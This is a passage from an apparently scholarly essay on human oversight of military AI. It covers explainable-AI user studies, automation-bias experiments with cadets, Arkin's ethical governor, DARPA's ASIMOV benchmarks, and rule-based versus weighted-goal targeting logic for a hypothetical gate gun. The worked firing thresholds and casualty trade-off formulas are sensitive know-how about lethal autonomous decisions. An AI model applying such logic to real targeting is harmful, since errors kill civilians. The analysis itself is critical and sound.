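In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted the papers that had tested their explanations with people. The team, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, spent three months working with a professional librarian to refine searches of Scopus, a large database of research papers. One search found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A narrower one found 253 that also contained a phrase suggesting that people had taken part in testing. Three readers scored each of these papers, and the team set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had evaluated their explanations with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

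That percentage is probably too low. The narrower search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed abstracts that mentioned only a "user study", a very common phrase. The larger set also includes scientific work that has little need for user tests. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to only 7%. They also cite a survey by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. One in five is probably a better guide to the prominent research, and it is still low for a field meant to help people understand something.

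The other findings do not depend on the search terms in the same way. Of the 237 papers whose abstracts mentioned human testing or feedback, 109 contained no human evaluation. Some of the evaluations in the other 128 were weak. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants, many used college students in place of pilots or doctors, and several relied on two or three experts. Many evaluations only asked people whether they found the explanation explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also finds that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, and suggests that differences in expertise explain many of the conflicting results, including those on automation bias.

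### DARPA's user studies

DARPA's Explainable AI programme did far more testing than most, with studies involving about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them under supervision. The results were mixed. One team compared combinations of heatmaps and displays of the rewards an AI expected from each move, and found that none was clearly best.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), from the team led by Charles River Analytics, reported a more encouraging result. The researchers recruited people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II, a strategy game. Participants defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers rigged the helper to fail in about a third of the attacks, under conditions they did not reveal. In one version, it stopped shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left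 quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

Participants played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper after studying explanations of its behaviour. The team gave the explanations between games because it judged the AI too complex to explain in real time. Participants watched replays, read aloud why the helper had taken particular actions, and compared examples of good and bad play. Afterwards they were better at recognising when the helper would fail, choosing when to use it, and playing the game. Some lured enemies out of the bottom-left quarter so that the helper would keep shooting. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations.

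The paper does not give the number of participants. The planted failures suited the method because a short rule described each one, and real failures may follow no such rule. The same team had earlier tried to explain an AI that played the arcade game Amidar well, but could not get sensible explanations. The AI turned out to have memorised good moves for familiar situations. Its score fell sharply when the team removed enemies, which should have made the game easier.

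Some participants understood the correct explanation of why the helper had failed but refused to believe it, because no human would fail in that way. Others decided that the helper was scared of large enemies. A soldier who attributes human emotions to a classifier will probably misjudge which mistakes it will make.

### Wrong advice with a convincing reason

In most civilian experiments, people see an explanation of each AI answer while they are deciding. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online workers judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

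Fluent explanations from language models can have a similar effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by written explanations, including an "extreme persuasion" version. People relied on the AI more when they had an explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not meaningfully change, and they were best at telling good predictions from bad ones when they saw the prediction alone. Extreme persuasion also slowed them down considerably. The breakdown by correct and incorrect predictions was exploratory, but it agrees with the earlier result.

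A likely reason is that this kind of explanation presents only the case for the system's answer, which mostly gives people grounds for accepting it. Even a wrong answer usually has some evidence behind it, such as the low rear axle of a van full of floor tiles, and the guard who checks will find that the axle really is low. The StarCraft participants, by contrast, learned the conditions under which their helper failed, which gave them grounds for rejecting its help.

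### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before the system shows its answer, which gives them something to compare the advice with and makes any change of mind visible. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one design, participants answered first and could then revise. In the others, they had to wait for the advice or click to request it. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an army that chose interfaces based on operators' preferences could easily choose a less effective one.

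People who make their own choice before seeing an AI's suggestion may still not study its explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. When the AI agreed with them, they took 54% as long over the second choice as when it disagreed. This saves time if both are right, but if a guard and a classifier both mistake a low van for a car bomb, their agreement makes the guard less likely to look for the error.

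The method also takes time, and a guard at the gate may barely have time for one judgement. It better suits a targeting cell that has an hour to examine a building.

### Automation bias in soldiers and civilians

Automation bias can lead an operator to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). Research that predates the current systems found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so improving a system can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

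Failures of the Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes these as failures of both people and machines, in organisations that favoured the automatic settings. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

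Horowitz and Kahn studied these errors in a military setting by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

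Horowitz and Kahn found that participants with the least AI experience had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, rising to 25% among those with moderate experience and falling to 16% among the most experienced. They conclude that a little knowledge encourages overconfidence in AI. But they counted every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so the results measure reliance more directly than error. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

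Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct and nobody could make this error. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

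Cadets were also more selective than civilians about when to change their minds. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when the researchers described it as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to how often civilians switched. The cadets seem to have used the information about testing sensibly, although the descriptions were misleading because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both.

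The comparison between cadets and civilians cannot isolate the effect of military training. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, took the survey three years after the civilians, and were much better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include participants who were already right and kept their answer. The cadets' total of 516 rounds covers roughly all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, not only those in which the advice contradicted them.

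Few experiments on automation bias have used military participants. Kahn and colleagues call theirs the first direct experimental evidence from a military population, but it did not test explanations. The evidence for giving explanations to soldiers under time pressure therefore comes largely from studies of students, gamers and online workers, most of whom faced no consequences for being wrong.

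### What an approval button shows

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A logged click does not show that the person approving a strike had enough information to spot a mistake, enough time to consider it, or a practical way to challenge the recommendation. Mysyshyn doubted that someone supervising several systems could notice a bad recommendation and intervene before harm occurred. She said AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

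The hearing opened with an example of successful judgement. In Kirkuk in 2004, Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The man's expression gave Ellison a reason to doubt that the gunfire was an attack, and an officer looking at a red box on a map might not have been able to see it.

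A strike in Iran raises the same concern about information. On the first day of the US-Iran war in February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but it had been walled off for about a decade, and the school had its own website. US military investigators concluded that American forces had probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon has not released their findings, and it is not publicly known whether AI helped select the target. If an approving officer saw only an old designation of the site, reviewing that information carefully would not have revealed the school.

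Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, called at the hearing for more AI education across the armed forces, with specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. The experiments give this proposal some support, since cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received and the StarCraft players learned when to do without their helper. Interface designers can also help by having operators make an independent judgement first and by making evidence easy to check. Human approval can therefore add something. Mysyshyn's argument could be read as denying this, but she did not go that far.

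Her argument is harder to answer when the operator has nothing to check. In the aircraft experiment's easier rounds, cadets could work out the answer by comparing the picture with a guide. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their analysis of wrong advice because the picture hid a feature that participants needed to verify the advice. An officer who receives a name and a risk score is in a position closer to that of participants in the harder rounds. Training might make that officer more suspicious, but the officer still couldn't tell from suspicion which names are wrong. The officer needs access to the underlying evidence, ideally from a source that the system did not use, and time to examine it.

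Procedures can also undo good training. Kahn and colleagues warn that personnel might be under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such an order would make the same mistakes as one with automation bias, and improving the screen's design would not change the order.

Mysyshyn called for tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system. An army could apply the method of these experiments in an exercise by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the operators approve. It would also have to include correct recommendations, because operators who rejected everything would catch every error. If a unit approved 18 of 20 planted errors, its approvals in the field would be weak evidence of control, even if the software logged them carefully.

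## Values written as rules and prohibitions

Armed forces already write many of their values down as rules. The most important rules for weapons are the rules of engagement, which are orders that state when and how a force may use them. According to Verdiesen's *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), in the Dutch forces a UN or NATO mandate sets the tasks of a mission, the rules of engagement follow from the mandate, and those rules determine how tightly people must control each weapon.

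A computer can check an order only if an engineer rewrites it as a condition that is either true or false. This is easy for an order not to fire outside a boundary, which needs only coordinates and a map. An order to spare hospitals needs a list of hospitals and a decision about how close to them fire is allowed. An order that allows fire at anyone showing hostile intent is much harder to rewrite. The engineer has to choose a proxy, such as speed or a raised weapon, and decide what level of confidence in detecting it is enough.

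### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known system of this kind in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. He hoped that robots would eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He called the system an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it can block or modify a lethal action.

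When a drone's control software proposes an attack, the governor first converts sensor readings, map data and mission orders into plain statements about the target, such as "inside the kill zone" or "near a cultural landmark". It gathers this evidence again for every proposal.

It then retrieves the constraints in force. Each one has a description that people can read, a record of its origin, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical form that the computer tests. Constraints from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, and changing them requires special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for the current mission go in a short-term store. The constraint that protects cultural property has this logical form:

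$$\text{TargetDiscriminated}\land\text{TargetNearCulturalLandmark}$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and". A target is "discriminated" when the system has identified it with enough certainty. If both statements are true, the constraint forbids the attack.

The governor tests prohibitions first, and any that applies stops the attack. If none applies, the drone may fire only if the rules of engagement oblige it to, for instance through an order to engage enemy convoys. When there is such an order, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. It blocks the attack if even the best combination would do more damage than the target's importance justifies. When a failed constraint makes it block an attack, the governor reports which one, so that the planning software or a commander can try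 something else.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated drone whose control software proposed to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It then found one from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack.

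These scenarios showed that the logic worked but did not test its reliability. The weapon data were hypothetical, and the drone had already identified the targets correctly. Arkin acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption, although he expected engineers to achieve it eventually. He later told the science and technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback, so he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

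### A rule for the gate gun

A similar rule for the gun at the gate might be:

$$\text{Permit}(v)\iff\text{InZone}(v)\land c(v)\ge 0.95\land\lnot\text{Emblem}(v)\land\lnot\text{Bystander}(v)$$

The gun may fire at vehicle $v$ if and only if all four conditions hold. The vehicle must be inside the target zone, and $c(v)$, the classifier's confidence that the vehicle is attacking, must be at least 0.95. The symbol $\lnot$ means "not", so the cameras must detect no red cross or red crescent on the vehicle and nobody on foot in the line of fire.

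Suppose a saloon car accelerates into the zone. The classifier's confidence is 0.97, and the cameras detect no emblem and nobody on foot. All four conditions hold, so the gun may fire. An ambulance then accelerates into the zone. It is also fast and low at the rear, so the classifier's confidence is again 0.97, but the cameras detect a red cross. The third condition fails, the gun does not fire, and the log records the reason. Under a cruder instruction to stop any vehicle above a set speed, the gun would have fired on the ambulance and killed its crew.

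Rowe considers if-then rules easier to understand and justify than principles based on weighing outcomes, but points out that the rules need thresholds. A designer who accepts a 0.6 probability of killing a civilian must be ready to justify that figure. The 0.95 in the gate rule also needs a justification, and neither the law nor the mathematics provides one.

People can also interpret the same threshold in opposite ways. Verdiesen asked experts to rank what an autonomous weapon should do about a threat to soldiers clearing a road, and twelve gave usable answers. In two of the options, the system was 99% confident that it had identified members of an opposing group. An expert in computer vision thought this too uncertain, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable. The panel ranked warning the soldiers and doing nothing else as the most acceptable option.

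### Checking a system from outside

The governor has to be built into the weapon's control system, which an army that buys a finished product may not be able to do. Verdiesen proposes a method that needs no access to the software, adapted from the Glass Box approach that Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues published in 2019. The method makes the standards around the system transparent but, despite its name, leaves the system itself closed.

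The people responsible for a deployment start with a value, state what it requires in that setting, and make each requirement more concrete until someone can check it. At the gate, the value might be the protection of civilians. One norm would be not to fire while someone on foot is in the line of fire, and the observable requirement would be that the gun's log contains no shot while the camera footage shows someone there. Meeting the requirement counts as following the norm only in that context, so a new deployment needs new norms. Norms can also apply to people, for example by requiring an operator to obtain approval before a flight or to review the data after it.

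Verdiesen gives two reasons for not looking inside the system. Manufacturers often keep their software secret, and the people who must act on a breach may not be trained to read code.

Verdiesen's example is an unarmed surveillance drone, which she chose because some of her fellow researchers were uncomfortable working on a weapon. The drone must stay inside its area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid an area of electronic warfare. Before the flight, the planners check that they have a map, suitable weather and the coordinates of all three areas, then calculate a route and seek approval. After the flight, someone compares the route flown with the three norms and notes any breach in the debrief report. The report can lead to different norms for the next mission. Verdiesen modelled both procedures in software but left a formal evaluation to later work.

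She calls this a toy example, and it covers the easiest part of the problem. All three norms are about coordinates, and they came from existing Dutch military practice, so the example did not test the step from a value to a norm. She also assumes that nobody can communicate with the drone in flight, so people discover a breach only after it lands. That delay is tolerable for a surveillance drone that strays across a line, but with the gate gun, people could first learn of a breach when someone has been killed.

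Checking inputs and outputs also does not show why a system complied. A gun that held its fire because it had detected a pedestrian would produce the same log as one that held its fire because the sun had blinded its camera. Running many varied cases in simulation can distinguish the two.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

DARPA, the agency behind the Explainable AI programme, is trying to turn such checks into a common scale. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a programme to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform in it. The programme does not build weapons or design algorithms for them. It defines military operational values as the principles and standards that guide military personnel during operations, and it emphasises following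 the commander's intent.

Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a two-phase, 24-month programme. He compares its intended scale to Technology Readiness Levels, which rate how mature a technology is. When DARPA announced the contracts, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

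DARPA's pages set out aims, and researchers at the contractors provide the detail. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose design closely matches ASIMOV's aims, and the team includes staff of Kitware, one of the seven contractors. The team starts from five principles, which require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and breaks them down in stages into 135 observables that a simulation can record. The test case is a small drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports what it finds. A language model turns a written scenario into settings for a simulator, and other software then produces thousands of variations with different weather, satellite-navigation quality and numbers of bystanders.

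Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100 and a pass mark. To pass at recognising a vehicle, for example, the drone might have to detect the vehicle in half of the camera frames that show it. The system's score on a group of observables is the lowest difficulty among those it passed, and a separate confidence figure is the share it passed.

The team's worked example shows an odd result of this method. A drone faces three observables with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes all of them, it scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest, that one drops out of the calculation and the score rises to 50, with 67% confidence. Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately, and the two figures together are informative. But a buyer who compared drones by score alone would prefer the one that failed the easiest observable.

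The meaning of "ethical difficulty" is a bigger problem. In the team's example for recognising vehicles, it depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time until noon. These make a vehicle harder to see, but they don't make the decision about it morally harder. The soldiers facing gunmen on an apartment roof would have a terrible choice even on a clear day. Users can write their own difficulty tables, so the framework could use better measures if someone devised them.

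*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) assumes that acceptable measures of ethical attributes already exist, and studies how to weight them in simulations. The three researchers work at the University of New South Wales, which also holds an ASIMOV contract. They would leave the commander to judge any principle that is hard to measure. That is sensible, but those principles may include most of the difficult ones.

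### Gaps, conflicts and the word "excessive"

The gate rule protects every vehicle with a red cross, so an attacker can gain that protection by stealing an ambulance or painting a red cross on a van. Under the law, a medical vehicle used to attack people loses its protection, normally after it ignores a warning. But if an engineer adds "unless the vehicle is attacking" to the rule, the decision again depends on the classifier, which was wrong about the real ambulance.

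Software can help to find such gaps before an enemy does. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a way to amend written rules for robots automatically. A language model takes a rule, generates a situation that challenges it, and makes the rule more general in response. (The resulting benchmark, ASIMOV, is unrelated to DARPA's programme of the same name.) However, this method misses any exceptions the model doesn't generate, and general wording is usually harder for a machine to check. For example, "Respect medical vehicles unless someone misuses them" covers more cases than a test for a red cross, but a machine can't establish misuse from camera images.

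Rules that forbid firing can also conflict with a duty to act. They can never conflict with one another, because holding fire satisfies them all. Suppose a car bomb enters the zone while a pedestrian is in the line of fire, and the bomb would kill twenty people in the buildings behind the gate. The gate rule blocks the shot. Arkin's governor would also block it, because it always lets a prohibition override an obligation.

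This is easier to defend for a drone than for the gate gun. Arkin argues that a robot does not need to claim self-defence and should value civilian lives above its own existence. If the governor stops a drone from firing, the usual result is a missed target or a lost machine, but the gate gun protects people, who could die if it doesn't fire. The commander could add an exception for cases where holding fire would lead to many more deaths, but the rule would then have to compare the lives lost either way, which requires a different method, weighted trade-offs.

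Proportionality, the duty to avoid excessive harm to civilians, requires a comparison. Arkin's prototype replaced "excessive" with a table that graded a target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and the expected collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. A target graded 1 justified no collateral damage, a 2 justified low damage, a 3 or 4 medium, and a 5 high.

A computer can apply this table instantly, but only after someone has decided what counts as low damage and which targets are worth a 5. The grades keep the vagueness of the word "excessive" but make it less noticeable. The table also permits any level of damage for a target graded 5. The governor's other prohibitions would still protect a hospital, but not a crowded street. Arkin's team described the values as purely hypothetical, and a real table could set stricter limits. But any table must fix in advance a judgement that the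 law expects a commander to make about a particular attack. Akay and colleagues also note that it is hard to quantify a mission's effects and weigh them against estimated casualties.

### One real attack in a hundred alarms

Even a complete and precise rule depends on what the system perceives, and this dependence is most dangerous when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 vehicles at the gate is attacking, and a seemingly accurate classifier raises an alarm for 95% of attacking vehicles and 1% of harmless ones.

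Out of a million vehicles, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are harmless. The classifier detects 95 of the attacks and misses 5. It also raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%$$

About 1 alarm in 106 is a real attack. If 1,000 vehicles pass each day, the guards would see about ten false alarms a day and one attack every ten days on average. A gun that fired automatically at every alarm would hit about 105 harmless vehicles for each attacker.

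Better detection barely helps, because almost all the errors come from the enormous number of harmless vehicles. Even a classifier that caught every attack would be right in only 1% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.01%.

The 0.95 threshold in the gate rule may not prevent this. Engineers often test a classifier on similar numbers of each kind of vehicle. With 100 attackers and 100 harmless vehicles, this one would raise 95 correct alarms and 1 false one, so 99% of its alarms would be right. If the engineers calibrated its confidence on that test, every alarm could satisfy the rule, and the log would show no breach, even at a gate where 99% of alarms are wrong. To avoid this, the engineers have to calibrate the classifier for the proportion of vehicles at the gate that are attackers, which they can only estimate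 and which the enemy can change.

A second sensor could cut the false alarms. If it had the same error rates, and the gun could fire only when both sensors raised an alarm, there would be about 100 false alarms per million vehicles instead of 9,999, and about 47% of alarms would be real. However, the gun would miss about 10 attacks in 100 instead of 5. The calculation assumes that the sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a van full of floor tiles might well fool both.

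Signs and barriers may help as much as a second sensor. Suppose they keep 99% of harmless vehicles out of the target zone, while every attacker drives in. The classifier then judges only 9,999 harmless vehicles per million and raises about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms are real and it misses no additional attacks. This is probably optimistic, because drivers who ignore the signs may be lost, frightened or in a hurry, and so look more like attackers than ordinary drivers do. Even so, requiring that a vehicle be in the zone is valuable because it removes most harmless vehicles before the classifier has to judge them.

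### Rules as outer limits

Defenders of rules can accept these limits and still prefer a rule to a model that nobody can read. A commander, a lawyer and a guard can all read the gate rule and argue about the 0.95, or ask why it omits school buses, before anyone is hurt. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the logic in his work does not have to be deep because the rules are so explicit in many cases.

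Rules also make breaches easier to see. If the log shows a shot at a vehicle outside the permitted zone, nobody has to debate what the designers intended. But if the log relies on the classifier's own labels, the killing of a family in a mislabelled car will appear as compliance, so investigators need independent evidence of what was there.

Rowe adds that automated principles could assess threats more objectively than people because they avoid emotional responses to particular nationalities or religions. A rule applies to everyone in the same way once the facts are supplied, but those facts may already be biased. In Rowe's own example, a system trained on American data in which friendly forces were tall might be more likely to identify short people as combatants.

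The strongest argument for rules is that they can set outer limits on other methods. Arkin's governor tests a proposed action regardless of how the control software chose it, so engineers could put one around a learned model. The prohibitions could also stay fixed while Arkin's "ethical adaptor" changes the system's behaviour in response to its consequences. Adding a prohibition can lead to deaths by letting a bomb through, but it can't make the system fire a shot it would not otherwise have fired.

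Prohibitions work best for limits that don't depend on identifying people or objects. A ban on firing outside a set zone, after a set hour or beyond a set number of rounds holds even if the classifier is wrong about every vehicle. Such limits still need reliable measurements. A drone's boundary may depend on a satellite signal that an enemy can jam, whereas a fixed gun can have a metal stop that prevents it from turning towards a market.

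## Values written as weighted goals

A goal function is a formula that scores possible outcomes by combining several weighted goals. It can settle questions that a list of prohibitions cannot, such as whether the gate gun should risk killing one pedestrian to save twenty people from a bomb.

In 2019 Elands, Huizing and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO proposed governing military AI in this way. Their everyday example is an automated car that scores its options on travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety. They prefer weights to rules because nobody can write a rule for every situation and only a trade-off can settle a conflict between rules. They also complain that commanders often measure effort, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped, and lose sight of the effects. Writing a goal function requires someone to state how much each effect is worth.

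### Who writes the function

Under the proposal, the legislature writes an ethical goal function, which includes the laws of war and should preferably apply to any operation. For each mission, the government and military authorities set strategic goals and rules of engagement. The commander then writes a mission goal function that must comply with all of these.

The machine estimates the current situation, predicts where each available course of action would lead, and selects the one with the best score. It explains the choice to the commander, who can approve or veto it. The commander or an operator can abort the mission later. The manufacturer tests the system beforehand, and the courts decide who is responsible if something unlawful happens.

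The machine may never alter its goal function. Aliman, Kester and colleagues explain the idea behind this rule in *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*. They separate what a system should value from its ability to solve problems, so that different people can be responsible for each and a legislature can change a weight without anyone rebuilding the planning software.

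There is an exception if no ethical goal function exists when a mission begins. The commander may then write that part too, and the legislature evaluates it afterwards. This is understandable in an emergency, but it gives the commander the hardest moral choices at a very bad time, even though the proposal was meant to relieve commanders of them.

### Expected value and the worst case

The machine rarely knows what an action will lead to, so it has to combine several possible outcomes into one score. Elands and colleagues mention two ways of doing this. One is to take the average, or expected, value:

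$$EU(a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s,a,s'),\qquad U=\sum_i w_i\,g_i$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ an action and $s'$ a situation that might result. $P$ is the probability of that result. The score $U$ adds up how far the result meets each goal, $g_i$, multiplied by that goal's weight, $w_i$. The machine picks the action with the highest $EU$. The other way is to score each action by its worst possible outcome and pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad:

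$$\max_a\,\min_{s'}\,U(s,a,s')$$

The gate gun example, with invented figures, shows how much depends on this choice. A car accelerates into the target zone, with probability $p$ of being an attack. If the gun holds fire and the car is an attack, the bomb kills 10 soldiers. If the gun fires, it stops the car but kills the driver and, on average, 0.3 bystanders. An innocent driver counts as a civilian death. A suicide bomber dies either way, so that death doesn't affect the comparison.

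Let each soldier's life have a weight of 1 and each civilian's a weight of $w$. Holding fire has an expected cost of $10p$. Firing has an expected cost of $w(0.3+1-p)$. Firing therefore scores better when

$$p>\frac{1.3\,w}{10+w}$$

If $p$ is 0.3, holding fire costs 3. Firing costs 1 when $w$ is 1, so the gun fires, but it costs 5 when $w$ is 5, so the gun holds. (If the people behind the gate were civilians too, $w$ would multiply both sides and cancel out.)

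| Weight on civilian lives | Expected value: fires when $p$ is above | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | Always fires |
| 5 | 0.43 | Always fires |
| 8 | 0.58 | Never fires |

The worst-case rule ignores $p$. The worst result of holding fire is 10 dead soldiers. The worst result of firing, if the bystander figure stays at its average, is the deaths of an innocent driver and 0.3 bystanders, a weighted loss of $1.3w$. The gun therefore fires at every car in the zone if $w$ is below about 7.7, even when the chance of an attack is one in a million, and at no car if $w$ is higher. This would be disastrous at a busy gate, though a worst-case rule makes more sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities and every option has a tolerable worst outcome.

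The expected-value rule also has a legal problem. With a weight of 1 on civilian lives, the gun would fire at a car that was 85% likely to be innocent, whereas Additional Protocol I requires forces to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Elands and colleagues suggest that designers could hard-code some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as a "red line" around the function. Keeping the gate rule's 0.95 threshold would do this, but the threshold would then determine almost every decision in this example, because the function would be stricter only if the weight exceeded 27.

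The calculation also needs the right $p$. In the earlier example of rare attacks, fewer than 1% of alarms were real. A gun that used that figure would not fire at either weight, which improves on using a confidence threshold alone. But if the gun used a classifier's output of 0.97 for the same car, it would fire at either weight, killing about 1.3 civilians to save 0.1 soldiers in expectation.

Less dramatic errors also matter. If software overstates $p$ by a factor of a little under four, a gun with a weight of 5 behaves like one with a weight of 1. The engineers who build the classifier therefore help set the values, however the division of powers is meant to work. Elands and colleagues see this already happening in collateral damage estimation software, where the designers decide which information to treat as noise.

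### Finding the weights

Few people could name the right value of $w$ if asked. Researchers try to infer it from people's decisions in choice experiments. If people saw the gate scenario with different probabilities and switched from holding fire to firing when the probability reached 0.3, their choices would imply a weight of 3.

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) used this method for civilian vehicles in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. Kester also worked on the TNO proposal. The team recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students, and analysed the answers of 87. Each participant saw 24 dilemmas and chose one of two actions by the vehicle or no action. The options varied in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the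 vehicle's action, and environmental damage.

The resulting function works in two stages. If one option would cause at most a minor injury and the other a severe injury or death, the vehicle takes the less harmful one. If both fall in the same group, it adds up weights for the six attributes and takes the higher total. The team estimated the weights with a logit model, which turns two totals into the probability that a person chooses option A:

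$$P(A)=\frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A}+e^{U_B}}$$

Software searches for the weights that make the participants' actual choices most probable. In the initial estimates for severe cases, a severe injury had a weight of 0.45 and a death had a weight of −0.70. In the model, this difference of 1.15 means that about 76% of people would choose the injury over the death if the two options were otherwise identical. The injury's weight is positive because the severe cases included nothing milder and so compared it with death, not because participants liked severe injuries.

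The function predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, against 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the usual convention, even tentative conclusions require 0.67. This disagreement limits how accurately any single function can predict people's choices. If people split 64 to 36 on a dilemma, even the best function gets 36% of their choices wrong.

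Gros and colleagues expected physical harm to outweigh everything else, so their experiment never paired a severe outcome with a mild one and did not measure the most important trade-off. The first stage's rule that avoiding severe harm always comes before the other attributes is therefore based on a pilot study of ten people. The rule may be sensible for cars, but a weapon's function would have to weigh severe harms to different people against each other, often with different probabilities.

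Armed forces could also ask the public about the systems themselves. In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) had 1,980 Australians choose improvements to the designs of a minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs. Each improvement had a price, and the budget covered only about a quarter of the options. They limited the budget because people who rate values one at a time tend to call all of them important.

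31% of participants left the submarine fully autonomous, and 61% required it to ask permission only when it was less than 99% certain. For the drone, 28% chose human-assisted decisions, 40% chose video recordings of the bombings and 39% chose an emergency communication system. In the largest cluster of opinion, with 58% of participants, nobody chose human assistance for the drone, while in another, with 19%, almost everybody did, so an average of the two would describe hardly anyone.

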